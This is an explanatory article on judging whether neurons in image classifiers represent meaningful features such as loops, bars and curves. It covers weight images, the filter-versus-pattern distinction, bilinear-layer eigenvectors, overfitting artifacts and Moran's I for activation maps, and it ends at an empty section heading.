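# How to tell whether a group of neurons in an image classifier represents a meaningful feature or a scattered pattern

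## What it means for neurons to represent a loop, a bar or a curve

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "the digit 7". Most are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using settings learned from labelled examples. Nobody programs in what a 7 looks like, so researchers study the network's internal parts to find out how it recognizes one. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often report that one part detects a loop, another a bar, and another a curve. Some of these reports are right, but in other cases the part only adds up pixels scattered across the picture, and the researcher has mistaken it for a loop detector. Researchers also make the opposite mistake of discarding a part that looks like noise but has a definite function.

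### Neurons, layers and weights

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in small grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, an introduction from a mathematics education site, describes a neuron as "a thing that holds a number". The number is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with a high activation "fires". Neurons sit in layers. In the example network the first layer holds the brightness of the 784 pixels, two hidden layers of 16 neurons follow, and the last layer has ten neurons, one per digit. Every neuron after the first layer computes its activation from the layer before it:

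*a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

The *x*'s are the activations in the previous layer, the *w*'s are the weights, and the bias *b* sets how large the weighted sum must be before the neuron fires. The function *f* is fixed. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and even this small network has 13,002 of them.

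A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so a researcher can display its 784 weights as a picture, called the weight image. 3Blue1Brown gives the example of a neuron with positive weights in one short strip and zeros everywhere else. This neuron fires when a stroke runs along the strip, but also when a big bright blob covers it. Negative weights above and below the strip prevent the neuron from firing on the blob, because the blob covers both the positive and negative weights and their contributions cancel, while a thin stroke covers only the positive ones. The weights then act as a template, a fixed picture that is compared with the input pixel by pixel, at one position and one size.

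This network is fully connected, so every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron has a small grid of weights, say 5 × 5, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the image. "Neuron" here means the whole channel, which has one set of weights and many activations. Those activations, laid out as a picture, form an activation map, which shows how strongly the neuron fires at each place. The part of the original image that can influence one activation is its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. If a stroke moves three pixels to the right, it may fall outside a fully connected neuron's template, whereas in a convolutional layer the peak in the activation map moves with it.

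Researchers also study neurons in combination. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, 0.8 times one neuron's activation minus 0.5 times another's gives a number that researchers can examine as if it were the activation of a single neuron. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. One reason to study directions is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier of photographs, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find better directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then inspect each direction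 as they would a neuron.

### What "feature" can mean

When someone writes that a network "has a loop feature", "feature" may mean a property of pictures or a piece of the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what the information is about, such as a loop. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the vehicles called features.

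A second distinction, within content, is between properties a person can name and properties the network uses. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, want a definition of a feature that does not depend on people. They point to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool the network. These may show that the network relies on regularities nobody has a word for. A person may also correctly observe that a neuron fires mostly on loops even though nothing later in the network uses that fact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, guard against this by requiring that a feature's activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. For a loop, the activation must rise when a loop is present, and raising or lowering it must change how the network responds to loops.

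Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without committing to any, though it was written with one in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists what a feature is among the field's most significant open questions. For the practical question of whether neurons represent a loop or a bar, it is enough to distinguish the terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and it is meaningful if a person can also state that property. A direction is where in the network one looks for the feature.

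### The doubt about discrete features

All this assumes that there are separate features to find. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions that assumption in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts the weak claim that networks represent some properties as directions, but doubts the strong claim that a long enough list of such directions, each with a plain meaning, would describe everything the network does. Smith gives the example of a loop counter in a program, a variable that is simple and essential but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could interpret it from the inputs alone. A second argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player can follow the rule for knights without having an internal representation of it, because the knowledge may be tacit in the way many small dispositions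 work together. Smith later decided that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that InceptionV1's curve neurons, each of which covers its own range of orientations, all read from one continuous structure in which orientation forms a loop. If so, a neuron for curves that open upwards represents a real part of that structure, but the number of parts depends on the tool used to divide it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly argues that dictionaries of directions break continuous structures into many partly redundant pieces.

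Other evidence supports the view that basic features exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reasoned that if they do, larger dictionaries should keep finding the same common ones. They trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on two models and found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to one of 131,072. Both models process text, so the result applies to image classifiers only by analogy.

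A claim about a bar or a loop needs only the weak version, which few people dispute. Smith's doubt matters for negative results. Even if a search finds no loop neuron or loop direction, the network may still treat closed and open figures differently, through many small effects that nobody would pick out individually.

### What a bar, a curve and a loop demand of a detector

3Blue1Brown hopes a loop neuron will respond to any loopy shape near the top of the image, not "just this exact loop of pixels." How hard it is to detect a shape this generally depends a great deal on the shape.

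A bar is a straight stroke at some angle. A bar detector has to respond strongly at that angle, respond less as the stroke rotates away from it, and not respond to a blob covering the same pixels. A single weighted sum can do this, at least for one position, if the weights are positive along a strip and negative on both sides of it.

A curve is an arc with an orientation and a radius, and a curve detector must distinguish it from a straight line with the same orientation. The curve neurons that Olah and colleagues describe respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, and they come in families that together cover all orientations. Neurons for circles, spirals or sharp corners do not count as curve neurons, even if curves help activate them. The radius matters because an arc that InceptionV1's curve neurons detect could pass for a bar in an MNIST digit. Across the full 28-pixel width of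 an MNIST image, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than two pixels.

A loop is closed, and closure is a property of the whole figure. A single weighted sum of pixels can match one particular loop, but it cannot detect loops in general. The smallest loop on a pixel grid is a ring of eight lit pixels around a dark one. A neuron can detect this ring if the eight pixels have a weight of +1, the centre has a weight of −1, and the neuron fires above 7.5. The ring scores 8, while a ring with one pixel missing and a solid block each score 7. Now suppose the same neuron should also detect a second ring, shifted so that its dark centre falls on *p*, one of the lit pixels of the first. Turning *p* off breaks the first ring and must silence the neuron, so the weight at *p* must be positive. Turning *p* on fills in the second ring and must also silence the neuron,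 so the same weight must be negative. Since it can't be both, no choice of weights works for both rings.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied this kind of limit in the 1960s. They said a property has order *k* if a weighted vote can decide it using pieces of evidence that each depend on at most *k* points of the picture. Convexity has order at most 3. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* reports that no *k* is large enough for connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. Closure is closely related, since a loop is closed when the background inside it is not connected to the background outside.

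As an exception, local counts are enough to tell whether a digit has a loop if the digit is all one piece, as most handwritten 0s, 6s and 8s are. The number of lit pixels, minus the number of lit pairs that share a side, plus the number of fully lit 2 × 2 blocks, always equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. For the small ring this is 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, because it has one piece and one hole. Removing a pixel gives 7 − 6 + 0 = 1, because there is still one piece but no hole. A convolutional layer can mark the pairs and blocks, and one neuron in the next layer can add them up over the entire image, so that neuron can detect a loop in such a digit even though nothing in its weights resembles one.

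### Three things that go by the name "scattered"

Researchers call a neuron or its workings scattered for three reasons. The neuron's weights may be spread over separate pixels, which is visible in an image of the weights. The neuron may fire at separate places in a picture, which is visible in an activation map. Or the network may represent one property across many neurons, which isn't visible in either the weight image or the activation map.

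A convolutional neuron's weights can form a clear pattern even when its activations are scattered across the image. For example, a neuron whose weights form a small template for upright strokes will fire once for each picket in a photograph of a picket fence. Its activation map will have bright spots from edge to edge, but the neuron still clearly detects upright strokes.

Whether a representation is spread over several neurons is also a separate question from whether any one neuron's weights or firing are scattered over the image. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers, each standing for one feature, into fewer neurons and then restore the list. In one case, five features had to fit into two neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network stored more than two of them by giving them overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call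 superposition. Each neuron took part in several features, even though these networks never received an image and so had no pixels or positions over which weights or firing could scatter. Likewise, in an image classifier, ten neurons may together represent a curve while each has a compact weight image.

Compactness and meaning can therefore combine in all four ways:

| | A person can state the property | There is no single property to state |
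|---|---|---|
| **Compact** | A strip of positive weights with negative flanks, which fires on a bar | Random weights after blurring: smooth patches that owe nothing to training |
| **Scattered** | The hole counter, which gives every part of the image the same say | Positive and negative weights on stray pixels that happen to separate the 4s from the 9s in the training set |

The stray pixels in the last cell carry a feature in Bereska and Gavves's sense only if the network relies on them, and even then the feature is not meaningful.

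Mixing up the cells leads to false claims about what a network does. Suppose a neuron fires in response to ink in a compact patch at the top of every 9, and a researcher concludes that the classifier recognizes a 9 by its loop. Opening a small gap in the loop should then change the classifier's output considerably. But if the neuron only adds up ink in that region, the gap removes just a pixel or two from the total, and the output stays about the same. Someone who sees a weight image like the hole counter's may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network has learned only pixel statistics and nothing about shape. And where many neurons jointly represent a loop, switching off any one of them may change almost nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use loops.

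## Evidence from the weights

The weight image of a neuron in the first hidden layer shows exactly how that neuron weights each pixel. Grant Sanderson, who makes 3Blue1Brown, hoped that the first hidden layer of the digit network would pick out short edges and that the second would combine them into loops and lines. His *Analyzing our neural network* reports that the trained network labels about 96% of new digits correctly, but its weight images look "almost random", with loose blobs instead of edges. The network also confidently classifies an image of pure noise as a 5.

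The network's answer to the noise image is weak evidence about what its neurons detect. Every training image was a centred digit, and as Sanderson points out, the cost function encouraged only confident answers. Even a network of perfect stroke detectors would not have been trained to give uncertain ones. The weight images are better evidence, but only about whether neurons detect edges. They can't show whether the second hidden layer detects loops, as Sanderson hoped, because each neuron there takes its input from 16 neurons rather than 784 pixels and so has no weight image of its own.

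### Shuffling the pixels

3Blue1Brown also remarks that nothing in the training algorithm uses the fact that some pixels are adjacent. This can be made exact. Choose one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and apply it to every image in the dataset. Then move each first-layer weight to the new position of its pixel. Every neuron still multiplies the same brightness by the same weight, only in a different order, so its weighted sum stays the same, and so does everything the later layers compute from it. If *x* is the image, *W* the matrix of first-layer weights and *P* the matrix that reorders the pixels, then

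*(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx*

because *PᵀP* is the identity matrix. To a person the reordered digits look like static, and so does the reordered weight image of even a perfect bar detector. The network's accuracy does not change at all.

So a fully connected network can handle shuffled images equally well. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that training also finds the shuffled weights as easily. The argument compares a network trained on ordinary digits with one trained on shuffled digits. Both start with the same weights, except that the second network's first-layer weights are shuffled the same way as the pixels. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel times an error term that all the neuron's weights share. Matching weights therefore change by the same amount at every step, so the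 two networks always make the same predictions. In practice the starting weights are random, but if each is drawn independently from the same distribution, every arrangement is as likely as its shuffled version.

The argument covers the common training methods, including Adam and AdaGrad, and the usual penalties on large weights. For plain gradient descent with Gaussian starting weights and a penalty on squared weights, Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that training gives the same predictions even if we replace the pixels with any rotated set of coordinates, each a mixture of all 784 brightness values. Even single pixels therefore have no special status in that setting. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights does make single pixels special, because it favours neurons that use few pixels, but it doesn't depend on whether those pixels touch.

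When a fully connected network has compact weight images, the compactness must come from the images it trained on or from how the training method interacts with them. In a convolutional network, the designer has already restricted each first-layer neuron to a small grid, so only the arrangement of weights inside the grid can be evidence of learning, not their compactness.

Real images favour compact weights under some conditions. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 200 hidden neurons to sort artificial 20 × 20 images into two classes. Some neurons developed localised weights, which together covered the image much as a convolutional network's filters would. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) describes the two properties of the artificial images that were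 meant to imitate natural ones: pixels far apart were independent, and the brightness values did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

The second property matters because correlation between neighbouring pixels is not enough to produce localised features. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) compares two standard methods for extracting features from 50,000 small photographs. Principal component analysis, which uses only how each pair of pixels varies together, produced periodic patterns across the whole picture. Independent component analysis, which searches for strongly non-Gaussian combinations of pixels, produced some localised features.

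Networks trained on handwritten digits can also learn stroke-like weights. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe work from 2009 in which Dumitru Erhan searched for the input of a fixed magnitude that makes a neuron fire most. In a network trained on MNIST, early neurons seemed to select lines and curves at particular positions. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this input is the weight image itself, rescaled, so the result is directly comparable with Sanderson's, where the same dataset gave loose blobs. One plausible reason for the difference is that Sanderson's network had only 16 neurons in its first hidden layer, too few to cover the picture with short strokes and still separate ten digits.

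### Filters and patterns

A scattered weight image may also belong to a neuron that computes something quite simple. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote about brain recordings, where researchers had been treating large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region took part in a task, but the same mathematics applies to pixels.

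Suppose that pixel A contains a signal plus some noise, and pixel B contains only the same noise:

*A = s + n*,  *B = n*

A neuron with weights (1, −1) on pixels A and B computes *A − B = s*, which is exactly the signal. B contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large as A's because subtracting B cancels the noise in A. Someone reading the weight image as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal is in both pixels.

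In handwriting, *n* might be the thickness of the pen. A neuron that detects a stroke in one place could correct for thick pens by subtracting ink somewhere else. The weights that do this could lie anywhere the amount of ink varies with pen thickness, so they need not follow the outline of any stroke.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to an input that is almost uncorrelated with the class. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues take two classes whose averages differ only in the first of two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Combining the channels this way raises the correlation with the label to 0.92.

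Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, since they extract a quantity from the data. They distinguish it from the *pattern*, which records how strongly that quantity is present in each channel. For one neuron with weights *w*, the pattern is

*a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)*

where *Σₓ* is the covariance matrix of the pixels, whose entries give how each pair of pixels varies together across the dataset, and *Var(w·x)* is the variance of the neuron's weighted sum. Equivalently, the pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the weighted sum, divided by that variance. In the example with A and B, if the signal and noise are independent and the signal has variance *σ²*, then *Σₓw* is (*σ²*, 0). Dividing by *σ²* gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in A alone.

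For several neurons at once, the formula becomes *A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹*, where the columns of *W* are the neurons' weights and *Σ_ŝ* is the covariance matrix of their weighted sums. If these sums are correlated, the pattern for one neuron depends on which others the researcher has included in the group.

Haufe and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal formed two blobs on the left side of the grid. A much stronger distractor also formed two blobs, one overlapping a signal blob and the other in the upper right corner. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Two kinds of penalty on large weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns computed from the same weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. Across datasets, all the classifiers consistently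 had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Haufe and colleagues stress that such weights are not a sign of a poor fit, because the classifier cannot remove the distractor without them.

Weight images are still needed alongside patterns, because a pattern depends on correlations in the dataset and can include pixels that don't affect the neuron. If two pixels are always equally bright but only the first affects the neuron, the neuron's pattern still gives both the same value. The weights are therefore the right evidence for what happens when someone alters a pixel, while the pattern is better for finding where the quantity occurs in ordinary images.

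Even random weights can produce a pattern with soft, connected patches. Neighbouring pixels vary together in most images, so multiplying any set of weights by *Σₓ* tends to blur it. A researcher who finds a stroke in a neuron's pattern therefore also needs to compute patterns for random weights, to check that the stroke doesn't come only from correlations between pixels in the dataset.

How a network uses its weights also affects what they look like. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compared two MNIST classifiers that have a single layer of weights. The standard one scores each digit by a weighted sum, *w·x*. The other uses the distance between the image and the weights, *‖w − x‖*, and gives digits with smaller distances higher probabilities. The two classifiers had almost identical accuracy, 92.49% and 92.50%, but their weight images looked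 very different. Only the distance-based classifier had weights near zero around the border of the picture.

The weights differ because the two classifiers use them differently. When a classifier chooses a digit by distance, training pulls each set of weights towards a typical example of its digit, which is dark at the border. These weights are much closer to a pattern than to a filter. The standard classifier's weights only have to produce the right sums, and a border pixel that is nearly always dark adds little to those sums, so it can keep almost any weight.

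### Bilinear layers

Weight images stop at the first layer because of functions like ReLU. Whether a hidden neuron contributes to the answer depends on whether it fires, which changes from image to image, so nobody can multiply the first layer's weights by the second's and read off a result that holds for every picture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. Each hidden neuron in a *bilinear layer* has two sets of weights, *w* and *v*, and multiplies the two weighted sums together:

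*g = (w·x)(v·x)*

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of inputs, *xᵢxⱼ*, with coefficient *wᵢvⱼ*. The table of these coefficients is the neuron's *interaction matrix*. The score for a digit, say 5, is *xᵀQx*, where *Q* is the sum of the hidden neurons' interaction matrices, each multiplied by the weight that connects its neuron to the output for 5. Since *xᵢxⱼ* and *xⱼxᵢ* are equal, averaging each entry of *Q* with its mirror image across the diagonal makes the matrix symmetric without changing any score.

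A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular *eigenvectors*, which in this case are directions in the input space, each with a number *λ* called its eigenvalue. They allow one to rewrite the score as a plain sum:

*score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …*

Here *v₁*, *v₂* and so on are the eigenvectors rather than the neurons' original weights. Each can be displayed as a picture, like a weight image, and each term involves only one eigenvector. An eigenvector with a positive *λ* is evidence for the digit, and one with a negative *λ* is evidence against it. Because of the square, an image can activate an eigenvector by matching either its positive or its negative regions, but the two cancel if the image matches both equally. Each eigenvector combines contributions from all the hidden neurons, so a researcher does not have to decide in advance which neurons form a group.

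A two-pixel case shows how this works and where it can mislead. Suppose the layer computes *x₁x₂*, which is large only if both pixels are lit. The symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with *λ* = ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with *λ* = −½, and so

*x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²*

The first eigenvector, which has a positive eigenvalue, responds even if only one pixel is lit. The second, which has a negative eigenvalue, cancels that response. Neither eigenvector alone represents the feature "both pixels lit", and someone who looked only at the first would wrongly describe the feature as "some ink here".

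Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for each digit in a small MNIST network with one bilinear layer. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were noticeably different from zero. The two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the top eigenvectors act as local edge detectors, and one of them detects the gap between trouser legs. The same decomposition also recovered the hidden labelling rule of a classifier from a public challenge.

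The strongest negative eigenvector for the digit 4 highlights a pattern that, if filled with ink, would most likely turn the 4 into a 9. Many people write a 4 with an open top, and closing that top makes a loop. If digits have a standard size and position, the network can therefore tell an open figure from a closed one by checking for ink in one place, without needing to detect loops in general.

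These eigenvectors account for most of what the network does. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This rules out the worry that the attractive weight pictures show components that contribute little to the network's output.

An eigenvector does not necessarily have a single meaning. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expect the strongest negative eigenvector for 1, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the picture, to cancel the response to 4s, as in the two-pixel case. In another eigenvector for 1, the positive and negative regions seem to correspond to strokes with different slants.

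They also predict that if each digit filled only one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain features from all four quadrants. The eigenvector would then look scattered when plotted, even though every part of it had a clear meaning. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, and the network's actual features may not be.

### How far the results repeat

Pearce and colleagues trained networks of each size five times and compared the top eigenvectors of different runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were between 0.8 and 0.9, and larger networks were generally more consistent. Two random directions among 784 pixels would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Eigenvectors match less closely between networks of different sizes. In the earlier paper, the best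 matches between a network of width 30 and one of width 300 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, though some of these pairs still looked alike.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) repeated the analysis on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a different function in the hidden layer. The new network's most important eigenvectors had similarities of at least 0.95 with those of the bilinear network, and the others had similarities of at least 0.5.

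Agreement between runs shows that the strokes are not an accident of the random starting weights. It is weaker evidence that the strokes are meaningful, since all the runs used the same training images. If three badly written 5s in the training set have ink in one corner, every run can learn to use that corner. The misleading weights in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues also recurred across datasets, because the distractor was always in the same place. Training the networks on separate halves of the data would be a stronger test, since individual odd images, at least, could not then explain the agreement.

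### Stray pixels and overfitting

The pictures are much less tidy when nothing in the training discourages large or fragile weights. The top eigenvectors of these unregularised networks concentrate on certain pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues found that adding random Gaussian noise to the training images largely removes these pixels from the eigenvectors, which looked more like digits as the noise increased. The noise was substantial. A typical digit has an overall magnitude of about 0.3, and noise of magnitude 1 leaves it heavily distorted but still recognisable.

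Noise has this effect partly because a neuron that puts weight on a pixel also picks up the noise in it, so a weight on a pixel that seldom helps now does more harm than good. The second reason is that noise gradually turns the filter into the pattern. If a linear neuron learns to predict a signal by least squares, its weights are *Σₓ⁻¹c*, where *c* is the covariance of each pixel with the signal. Up to scale, *c* is the pattern. Adding independent noise of variance *τ* to every pixel changes the weights to *(Σₓ + τI)⁻¹c*, where *I* is the identity matrix. As *τ* grows, *τI* dominates the sum and the weights become proportional to *c*.

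The example with pixels A and B shows what this costs. If the signal and the shared noise *n* both have variance 1, then training with added noise gives weights proportional to (1 + *τ*, −1):

| Variance of added noise | Weights on A and B | Correlation with the signal on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.89 |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 0.74 |

As noise increases, the weight image moves closer to the true location of the signal, but the neuron becomes worse at extracting that signal. With limited training data, noise can instead improve the neuron, because it also prevents the network from memorising chance patterns in the data. A cleaner weight image can therefore accompany either a better or a worse detector.

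This matters for Pearce and colleagues' claim that one can identify overfitting by looking for spatial artifacts in the top eigenvectors. Overfitting means relying on regularities that hold in the training images but not in new ones. In a causal test, they took an eigenvector from an unregularised network and kept only the part on edge pixels lit in fewer than 1% of the images. They used this part as a mask, a faint picture that can be added to any digit. Adding the mask made the network misclassify digits more often than adding the same values in a random order did. So the network's answers depend on these edge pixels and on their particular arrangement.

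But dependence on stray pixels doesn't prove overfitting. If a pixel is dark in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks unused weights, because training otherwise adjusts them in proportion to the pixel's brightness. A mask that matches those random weights will activate the eigenvector too, even though the network learned nothing from the pixel. Stray weights may also cancel noise, as with pixel B, or respond to a real but rare feature, such as a long tail on a 9.

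One could separate these explanations by setting the stray weights to zero and measuring accuracy on the training images and new ones. If only the training accuracy falls, the weights were overfitted. If neither changes, they were probably leftovers. If both fall, the network was using the pixels in a way that also helps it classify new images.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that adding noise at every layer removed the peripheral weights and raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%, or about 29 fewer errors in 10,000. This fits the overfitting explanation but does not confirm it, because the noise affected every weight and the gain may have had little to do with the peripheral ones. When they also added weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, the pictures of the eigenvectors became cleaner still, but accuracy fell back to that of the unregularised network. Two networks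 can therefore be equally accurate even if one has cleaner eigenvectors.

Smooth weight pictures can also mislead, because a network that produces them may still be overfitted. Pearce and colleagues also trained networks on images of digits that they had shifted by up to seven pixels, rotated or blurred. These networks still overfitted near the edges, but the spots that would have revealed it had spread into smooth patches. Adding noise that varied smoothly across the image also failed to remove the overfitting. Anyone who searched those weight pictures for isolated pixels would have found few and wrongly concluded that the network had not overfitted.

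Images that don't look like digits can still activate an eigenvector that does. Pearce and colleagues took an eigenvector resembling a 3 from a network trained with noise, and computed an input that activates it but not the other leading eigenvectors. The input does not look like a 3, but adding it to images of other digits lowered accuracy considerably more than adding a scrambled version did.

They also give conflicting accounts of how noise affects the number of eigenvectors that matter. In the main discussion, they say that more noise concentrates the computation in fewer eigenvectors. In the appendix, they measured the number and found that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it. Their measure was the square of the sum of absolute values, divided by the sum of squares, which equals *k* for a list of *k* equal values and zeros elsewhere. The measurement is better evidence than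 the general statement, and it suggests that noise makes each eigenvector more specialised while spreading the computation over more of them.

### Weights in larger image models

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) extends these ideas beyond small digit networks. Its method uses quadratic functions instead of single directions to describe a network's activations, and determines their geometry directly from the weights. A quadratic function can describe a closed curve, such as the circle *x² + y² = 1*, which a single direction cannot. The method may therefore be well suited to continuous properties such as the orientation of a curve.

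Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together. Because the neurons in these models are hard to interpret one by one, Chen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates part of the transformer's computation using a few active features at a time. Each feature has one vector of weights for input and others for output. Multiplying one feature's output weights by another's input weights gives the strength of their connection without using any images.

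These raw strengths were a poor guide because two strongly connected features may almost never be active in the same picture, in which case the connection has little effect. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each strength by how often the two features were active together. To compare the methods, they selected the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes, replaced their activations with average values and measured the loss of accuracy. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 with features chosen by raw weights, to 0.50 with features chosen by joint activity alone, and to 0.22 with features chosen by the combination. Replacing the activations of random features did not lower accuracy. The methods ranked in the same order in two other vision transformers, but the differences were smaller.

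As with filters and patterns, the weights became much more informative once Chen and colleagues combined them with statistics from real images. But these weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the transformer only as well as the transcoder imitates it. To find out what any feature stood for, the researchers still had to look at the images that activated it most and where in those images it was active.

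## Evidence from activation maps

The bright areas in a neuron's activation map don't reliably show what the neuron detects. A well-defined feature can have a scattered map, as with the picket fence, so bright spots all over the picture don't prove that the neuron detects nothing in particular. In vision transformers, a feature sometimes fires far from the part of the image that made it fire, so a neuron whose map is bright over a loop may not be detecting loops.

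### A score for how scattered a map is

Moran's I, a standard statistic for spatial data, measures whether neighbouring cells of a grid tend to lie above or below the average together:

*I = (N / P) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²*

*N* is the number of cells, *x̄* is their average value and *P* is the number of neighbouring pairs. The upper sum runs over those pairs and the lower sum over all the cells.

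In a 4 × 4 map with one inner column on (1) and all other cells off (0), the average is 0.25, so the cells that are on lie 0.75 above it and the others lie 0.25 below. If only cells that share a side count as neighbours, the grid has 24 neighbouring pairs. Three pairs have both cells on and contribute 0.5625 each, thirteen have both off and contribute 0.0625 each, and eight are mixed and contribute −0.1875 each. The total is 1. The squared deviations of the 16 cells add up to 3, so *I* = (16/24) × (1/3), or about 0.22.

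If four separate cells are on instead (the first and third in the top row, the second in the third row and the last in the bottom row), no neighboring pair has both cells on, eleven pairs have one cell on and one off, and the score falls to about −0.28. Cells placed at random score −1/(*N* − 1) on average, which is −0.07 here. The standard deviation for random placements of four cells on such a small grid is about 0.18, so neither pattern would be surprising by chance. On a 16 × 16 grid, a common size in vision transformers, the standard deviation for random values is only about 0.05.

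The same calculation for other shapes shows where the score fails:

| Map | Pairs with both cells on | Mixed pairs | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, one inner column | 3 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4, four separate cells | 0 | 11 | −0.28 |
| 4 × 4, diagonal bar | 0 | 12 | −0.33 |
| 4 × 4, alternate columns | 6 | 12 | 0.00 |
| 5 × 5, 3 × 3 ring in the middle | 8 | 16 | 0.21 |
| 5 × 5, the ring without one mid-side cell | 6 | 16 | 0.16 |
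| 5 × 5, an H of seven cells in the middle | 6 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 5 × 5, solid 3 × 3 block in the middle | 12 | 12 | 0.46 |

The diagonal bar scores lower than the four stray cells because its cells touch only at their corners. If diagonal neighbours also count, the bar rises to 0.02 while the stray cells stay at −0.27, so the choice of neighbours can reverse the ranking. Alternate columns score 0, close to chance, even though they are regular and resemble what a detector of upright strokes would produce on a picket fence.

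Moran's I is of little use for identifying loops. It measures clumping, based on how many neighbouring cells match, and is almost unaffected by whether a shape is closed. Removing a cell from the middle of one side opens the ring but lowers the score only from 0.21 to 0.16, the same score as the H. Filling in the centre also destroys the loop, but it more than doubles the score.

A high score needs a control, just as a smooth weight pattern does. The control here is a set of activation maps for random directions in the same layer, computed on the same pictures. These maps can also be smooth, because neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields.

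### Matching maps to labelled concepts

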